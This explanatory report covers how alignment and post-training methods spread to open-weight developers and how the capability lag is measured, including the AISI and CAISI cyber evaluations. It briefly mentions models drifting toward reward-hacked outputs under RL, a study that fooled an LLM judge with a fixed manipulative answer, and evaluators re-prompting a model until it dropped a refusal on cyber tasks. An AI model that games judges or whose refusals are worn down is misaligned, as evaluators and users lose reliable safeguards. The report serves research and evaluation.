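# How quickly alignment techniques spread to open-weight and non-frontier developers

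## What are alignment techniques, and what does it mean for them to spread?

Alignment techniques are training methods that make a language model do what its developer or its users intend, which usually includes declining requests that would help someone cause harm. Developers apply them during post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other leading companies devised many of the alignment techniques in use, and other developers have adopted them at very different speeds.

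Some models are released to the public straight from pretraining. On 5 November 2026 the Chinese company Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which cannot yet serve as a chatbot, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. Baidu means it for developers who want to do the rest of the training themselves. Such a model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's pretrained model of 2020. When given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, the big bang and evolution. This was a reasonable prediction, because on a web page such a line may well appear in a list of similar ones.

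### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that answers requests. The recipe has three steps, and most later post-training derives from it. OpenAI researchers had already used the same approach, mainly to train models to write summaries, and the 2022 work extended it to the full range of customer requests. The moon-landing request can illustrate each step, although in the real project each step had its own pool of prompts.

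In the first step, a contractor writes a good answer to a prompt, say three sentences that a child could follow. OpenAI hired about 40 people for this and the later labelling, and this step drew on about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the model's training on these examples, adjusting its parameters so that the contractor's words become more probable after that prompt.

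For the second step the fine-tuned model writes between four and nine answers to the request. One may be accurate but too long for a child, another may get a fact wrong. A contractor ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine yields 36, and the team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. With these it trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

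loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the contractor preferred, y₂ the other answer and r the score. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, σ gives 0.73, which amounts to a 73% forecast that the contractor would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training moves them towards the contractor's order.

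No human looks at the answers in the third step. The model receives the moon-landing request and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with about 31,000 prompts in the pool. A model under this pressure can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty. The model maximises

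r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer y, p₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An answer that the SFT model would almost never have written must therefore earn a much higher score. Training against a reward model of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later methods change parts of it: direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a check of the answer, such as running a test, in its place.

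InstructGPT's answer to the request began "People went to the moon". Across OpenAI's test prompts, the contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues report using 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures suggest that computing power was not the main obstacle for anyone who already had a pretrained model. A trained team of contractors and a stock of real customers' prompts were probably harder to get.

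RLHF at first made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text back into the third step.

### Helpfulness without refusal

The recipe doesn't specify what the contractors should reward. During training, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting model mostly followed instructions. When instructed to be maximally biased, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem and in the meantime relied on reviewing its customers' applications,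 filtering content and monitoring for misuse. These safeguards depend on the company running the service, so a model that someone downloads and runs at home has only what training put into its parameters.

The results for truthfulness were better. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues chose not to call this honesty, because measuring honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which they could not read.

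Later developers handled helpfulness and safety separately. Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, according to Nathan Lambert's history of post-training recipes, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. A developer who copies a design like this can keep the helpfulness reward model and leave out the safety one, and the resulting model will still follow instructions.

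*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that come close to a controlled comparison, because three developers had each post-trained the same pretrained model, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Developer and model | Skills, without safety | Six safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 78.1 | 86.8 |
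| Nous Research, Hermes 3 | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

Hermes 3 scored within six points of Tülu 3 and Meta's model on skills such as mathematics and coding, but about 21 points lower on safety. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit) ran the tests. It could see the same safety tests while developing Tülu 3 and had no unseen set to check against, so Tülu 3's safety score should be discounted somewhat. This doesn't affect the gap between Hermes 3 and Meta's model. The models are old by now, but they show that a developer can get most of the usefulness that post-training brings with much less of the caution.

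There is also a commercial reason to expect the techniques that make models more useful to spread first. Capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Any developer who wants a competitive model therefore has to learn post-training, whether or not it wants the model to refuse requests.

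### Open, closed, frontier

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. CafeF reported that the download is about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors, so only people with access to that hardware can run it. Very large operators also need a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, sets fewer conditions on its V4.1 Flash, which has the permissive MIT licence, as Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

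Many people call all of these models "open source". In AI the phrase mostly refers to open weights, as the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily acknowledged in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). A fully open model includes more than the weights. Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its training data, code, intermediate versions, training logs and a technical report, as Lambert, then at the institute, described in *Olmo 3* (Interconnects). Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two, since Nvidia publishes most of their data. The difference matters a good deal for the spread of techniques, because outsiders can use and alter a post-trained model if they have its weights, but they also need the data and the recipe to repeat the training.

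Whether a developer is at the frontier is separate from whether it releases open weights. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time. Anthropic is one because Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on a set of professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. All other developers are non-frontier, including universities, institutes such as Ai2, volunteer groups and smaller companies.

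"Open" and "non-frontier" developers are different groups, though the distinction mattered little a few years ago. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (the maker of the GLM models) and Alibaba are large companies that publish weights and work near the frontier, though how near depends on the test. On SemiAnalysis's tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 5.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%. These companies also have far more money than an academic laboratory. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews (*중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*). Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes an award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek raised in those two months. A technique that DeepSeek picks up within weeks may still be beyond Ai2's resources.

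Companies also switch between open and closed releases. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that Alibaba promised in August 2026 to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top series to be opened, but three months later offered a preview of its successor, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only, without saying whether it would release the weights. OpenAI had long favored closed models before it released the open-weight gpt-oss, which OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats as a significant shift. "Open-weight" therefore describes a model, and it describes a developer only while that developer keeps releasing weights.

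### Three kinds of lag

How far open-weight and non-frontier developers are behind depends on which lag one measures. Capability lag is how long ago closed models were as capable as the best open-weight model is now. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an average of four months for early 2026. Reproduction lag is the time from a method's first description to a working public copy by outsiders. Adoption lag is the time from that first description to the method's use in another developer's released model.

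The InstructGPT recipe shows how adoption, reproduction and capability lags can differ. Ouyang and colleagues published it in March 2022. Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model trained with several rounds of RLHF, in July 2023, so Meta's adoption lag was 16 months. Reproduction is harder to date. Tülu 2 and Zephyr-β, two fully open projects from 2023, used what Lambert and colleagues describe as simpler and cheaper pipelines, so they count as reproductions only if substitutes for parts of the original are acceptable. Llama 2 did not close the reproduction gap, because its weights do not contain the human comparisons used to train it. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers, came with its post-training data. Adoption can therefore happen well before reproduction. The capability lag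 is separate from both, since it would have been the same in July 2023 if Meta had reached Llama 2's scores with another training method.

The starting date is also debatable. Ouyang and colleagues traced their method to work from 2019 and 2020 on narrower tasks. Counted from 2019, Meta's adoption lag is about four years. Private use makes the date harder to set, because OpenAI had an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, on its service from January 2021. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default a year later, it said in a footnote that the deployed versions used a "slightly different training method" that it had not yet published. An outsider who followed the paper exactly would therefore not have had quite the same model as OpenAI's customers.

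Adoption can now be much quicker. In January 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi described multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a developer trains several specialist models and then trains one general model to match them on text that the general model produces. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek used the method in V4 in April and Nvidia used it in Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, three and five months later. However, all three are large companies, and the method serves mainly to combine skills such as mathematics and coding in one model. The pace may be quite different for a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests, or for a developer with Ai2's budget.

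## How is the distance between open and closed models measured?

Measuring the capability lag requires a score shared by open and closed models and a rule for converting a difference in scores into time. The three main ways to get scores are to have people vote between answers, have a language model judge them, or use a statistical model to combine many tests into one index. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of that spread comes from the choice of measurement method.

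### Human votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site shows the models' names. OpenAI's contractors made the same kind of comparison for InstructGPT, but on the arena anyone can vote and choose the question.

The operators turn the votes into a rating R for each model. They choose the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable, on the assumption that

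P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. The RLHF reward model uses the same logistic function on a different scale.

Most visitors won't run a program or check a proof before voting, and they tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. In August 2024 the operators introduced style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the rating formula as separate terms to keep their effects out of the ratings. As a result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the table, and GPT-4o mini moved down.

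Developers can also influence their own ratings. In April 2025 Meta announced a score that put Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, second on the site. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, whose weights Meta had not released. The gap between open and closed models, measured on the arena that week, would have been almost zero. The downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth.

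In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the arena of favouring large companies more generally. They counted 27 unannounced variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and Meta could withdraw the weak ones. Keeping only the best-scoring variant raises the score even when no variant is really better. If a rating has a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, training on arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar questions.

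The operators replied that any developer may test before release, and that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases, a rule they tightened after the Llama 4 affair. They also pointed out that the training experiment used a language model as judge rather than human voters. Fresh votes after release take the luck out of a score, but a company with more trials and more data still has an advantage because it learns faster what voters like. Most open-weight developers had less of both, so the arena may have made them look further behind than they were.

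### A language model as judge

Votes take time to collect, and a small project may never get enough of them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 as the judge instead. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. When GPT-4 instead chose the better of two answers, it agreed with human judges 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

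The same work also found faults in GPT-4 as a judge. When two similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It wrongly rated an answer higher in about 9% of cases when the answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, and two weaker judges did so in about 91%. GPT-4 may also favour its own answers, though the data were too limited to settle that. Such a bias would inflate the scores of open models trained on GPT-4's output. The Vicuna project, which built an early open chatbot, relied on GPT-4's scores when it claimed to have reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

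AlpacaEval, from Stanford University, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed reference model and reports how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length shifts the result. The reference model, a version of GPT-4, wins 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to be concise its win rate fell to 23%, and when they told it to be wordy the rate rose to 64%. Their correction fits

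P(judge prefers the model) = σ(q + l + d)

where q stands for the difference in quality between the two models, l for the effect of the difference in length, and d for how each copes with the difficulty of the particular request. They then set l to zero and recalculate the win rate. The spread from 23% to 64% shrank to between 42% and 52%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

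Agreement with the arena is only as informative as the arena is accurate. A judge can also be manipulated in ways unrelated to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) answered every request with the same text, worded to confuse the judge, and it won 86.5% of comparisons after the length correction.

### Composite indices

Mathematics problems and programming tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a judge, but each test is informative for only a few years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, gave 58 problems from a Stanford school tournament to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by Z.ai. GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% of them and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95.7%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 would have no lag if this were the only test.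 Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model rankings, now lists several formerly standard tests as "legacy evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

An index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. The technique, item response theory, comes from the study of human examinations. In CAISI's version the probability that model i solves task j is

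p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if enough other models took both tests, much as one can compare pupils from different years. CAISI fitted its overall index to 35 models and 15 benchmarks and scaled it so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, exactly as in the arena's ratings.

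The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related framework, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. The framework assumes nothing about how fast models improve. The benchmark scores come from many sources, and for older tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Epoch AI uses scores that developers reported themselves. It rescales such tests so that guessing earns zero. The index's units are arbitrary, but equal steps are meant to represent equal progress. At launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

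Artificial Analysis has a similar index, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate over the company's own tests. Raschka (2026) used it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate the newest set of lags. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights were released.

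| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The measured lag is smallest on the day an open model is released, because it then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its lag would be 52 days if counted to the day Moonshot first offered it as a service. Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the leading Chinese and American open models were about three months apart. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

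Some analysts reject using a single scale across many years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits only its own period. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), use different tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era it took 4.8 months if Claude Opus 4.5 is the starting point, or 6 months if GPT-5.2 is. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for such a trend, particularly when the last figure depends on which model is chosen as the starting point.

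Two reasonable methods can give very different results, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka counts 130 days from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to R1's release on 20 January 2025. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

### How Epoch arrives at four months

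The average lag of four months that Epoch AI reported for early 2026 depends on a definition of catching up that is generous to open models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by then and found the most recent date on which the frontier leader was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

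Epoch tests significance with a bootstrap. It redraws the benchmark scores many times, sampling at random from the existing scores with repeats allowed. Each time, it refits the whole index and compares the open model with each past leader. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. An open model that is probably somewhat worse than a closed one can therefore count as its equal. If Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

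Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. If Kimi K2.6 was still the best open model on 28 May, the last day of Epoch's window, the lag would by then have been more than six months. The lag may be shorter under the 5% rule, because the two scores are less than 2 points apart and each is uncertain by several points. If Kimi K2.6 won at least 5% of the redrawn comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch would count the lag only from the date a clearly better closed model took the lead.

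The gap in points can be calculated without such a rule. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of task length, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open models can.

It is less clear whether the gap has grown. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. But Epoch refits the index as results come in, and individual models' scores can change substantially. Kimi K2 was 15 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 table but 9 points below in the May 2026 table. Given revisions of that size, a change in the average gap from 7 points to 8 is weak evidence of a trend.

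Extrapolating a trend from one index is even riskier. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and got a projection, which he did not believe, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he did the same for 18 of the company's measures, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days.

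### Public and private tests

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the gap may be too short. Closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so public releases can lag behind the actual frontier. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune more heavily for public ones.

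Another method measures the gap on each benchmark separately, without an index. It sets score thresholds, say every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model doing so. On several benchmarks, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 again give a gap of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the method puts open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. These estimates are rough because few benchmarks include every important model, and someone has to decide which missing model would have changed the result. They also leave out every threshold that no open model has reached yet.

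The difference has several possible explanations. Open models' training data may have included test questions, or developers may have trained the models on very similar problems. Hosting could also contribute, because owners of private tests often run open models through third-party hosts to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI also had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that counts as private, and that access could make the gap on that test look too large.

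CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 makes the hosting explanation less likely, at least for that model. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared a well-known public programming test with PortBench, a private one it had written itself.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
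| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Relative to Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 does almost as well on the private test as on the public one. The gap grows from 12 points to 19, but the same difference in ability produces a smaller point gap near the top of a scale, and Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

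A larger revision came on 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of its Intelligence Index to private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The gap was wider still among models that could be downloaded that day, because the open leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, had not yet been released. The best models with published weights scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the private questions and hidden answers cannot account for all of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

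Everyday use may show a gap that benchmarks miss. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

### Cyber capabilities

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in computer security, where attackers as well as defenders can use an open-weight model that can break into systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

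AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times. CAISI used the formula above to combine other cyber tests into an index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a figure from a separate cyber version of Epoch's index.

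| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber index | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6–7 months |

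AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck there either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task. The networks have no defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also capped each run by the amount of text processed rather than by cost, which matters because the open models are cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices.

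AISI warned that the July figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Kimi K3 was an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, the strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The assessment gives no lag in months, but Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, was clearly further from the frontier on this skill.

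Reports sometimes overlook this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found on cyber as a gap "in intelligence", and suggests that the overall gap could grow to nine months as the US tightens chip controls and American companies guard against distillation. Other specialised tests show similar lags. For example, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

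A lag also shows only a model's position relative to other models. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, despite its distance from the frontier, had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Capability without alignment

These lags don't measure whether an open model has had the same alignment training as the closed model it matches. Capability evaluators try to get around refusals. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the safeguards around the models switched off, to measure their full capabilities. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task, AISI tried again a few times until it complied. This makes sense for finding out what an attacker could achieve, but a model that refuses nothing gets the same score as an equally capable one that refuses a lot.

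General indices measure little of alignment. The current Artificial Analysis index gives 5% of its weight to not making up answers and the rest to knowledge and completed work. Human voters and model judges come closer to measuring alignment because they reward answers that do what the user asked, but a well-founded refusal will probably lose to an answer that complies. A capability index would place Hermes 3 close to Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, although Hermes 3 did far worse on safety tests.

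## Did the first open chat models match ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without publishing its weights or training data. By the end of March 2023, two university teams had built chatbots for a few hundred dollars each that seemed to perform about as well as OpenAI's models, but closer testing in May and June showed that they did not. All these models are long obsolete, but they were an early test of how much of an assistant outsiders could copy cheaply.

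### The LLaMA weights

The chatbots were cheap because Meta had already paid for the pretraining. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of pretrained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to academic researchers. Each model took more than 80,000 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor) to train, according to Databricks (2023), a data-management company that soon built its own chatbot. Researchers had to apply for access, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the release, someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

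After the leak, people could experiment without Meta's approval. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, by the software developer Simon Willison, lists what happened over three days in March. One hobbyist got the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per word fragment, and another got it running on a phone. But the leak did not change the licence, so a company that sold a LLaMA chatbot would still have breached Meta's terms.

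### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

LLaMA only continued text, so turning it into an assistant required examples of requests with good answers. OpenAI had paid contractors to write such examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write most of them. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each an instruction with one worked example, and then used GPT-3 to generate more by repeating a four-step process.

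1. They drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 had written in earlier rounds, and had GPT-3 continue the list. It might add an instruction to decide whether a tweet is political.
2. They had GPT-3 decide whether the new instruction was a classification task, with 31 instructions from the original pool as a guide.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first ("political") and then a tweet to fit it. When it wrote the input first, most inputs tended to call for the same answer.
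4. A filter removed failed examples and any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. The rest joined the pool.

GPT-3 generated about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a sensible task but only 54% were correct in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations.

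Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 itself had generated. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model trained with RLHF, rewrite the answers, and the resulting model did 10% better. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers, then trained LLaMA 7B on them. This made the method a form of distillation, since a small model was now learning from a stronger one.

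The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning cost less than $100 and took three hours on eight GPUs. Those 24 GPU-hours were about 0.03% of what Meta had used to pretrain the same model.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43% and 58%. The test did not include ChatGPT. In a later test, in which GPT-4 judged answers to 805 requests, a LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca's data beat text-davinci-003 only 21% of the time.

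Alpaca appeared a year after Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, but that gap does not measure how long it took to reproduce the full method. Taori and colleagues reproduced only the first of the three steps, supervised fine-tuning, and relied on a model that OpenAI had already aligned. They restricted Alpaca to academic research because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models, and their own lack of adequate safety measures. They later took down the public demonstration, citing its cost and the weakness of their content filters.

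### Vicuna and the 90% claim

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March. LMSYS was a student-led group, based mainly at Berkeley, that later launched Chatbot Arena. The group collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and trained LLaMA 13B on them in a day for about $300. Because these were real conversations, often with several turns and long answers, Vicuna's replies were more detailed than Alpaca's.

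To test Vicuna, LMSYS used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions in eight categories. It then gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer alongside another chatbot's and had it score each out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and LMSYS reported this as more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

The other totals show that the percentage meant little. The untuned LLaMA 13B, which had no training in answering questions, still received 74% as many points as Vicuna, so a gap of 8% on this scale could be large. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. It scored 704 against a 13B version of Alpaca, 66 points more than it scored against ChatGPT. Only 55 points separated Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and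 code, and its later MT-Bench study measured several biases in language models used as judges. At most, the test showed that GPT-4 often found Vicuna's answers to short questions almost as good as ChatGPT's.

### Doing without OpenAI's answers

Other projects tried to avoid the legal restrictions. On 24 March, Databricks released Dolly, a fine-tuned version of an open model that was already years old. The company's chief executive told VentureBeat that the fine-tuning took "30 bucks, one server and three hours". Dolly followed instructions surprisingly well, which suggests that basic instruction-following did not require LLaMA.

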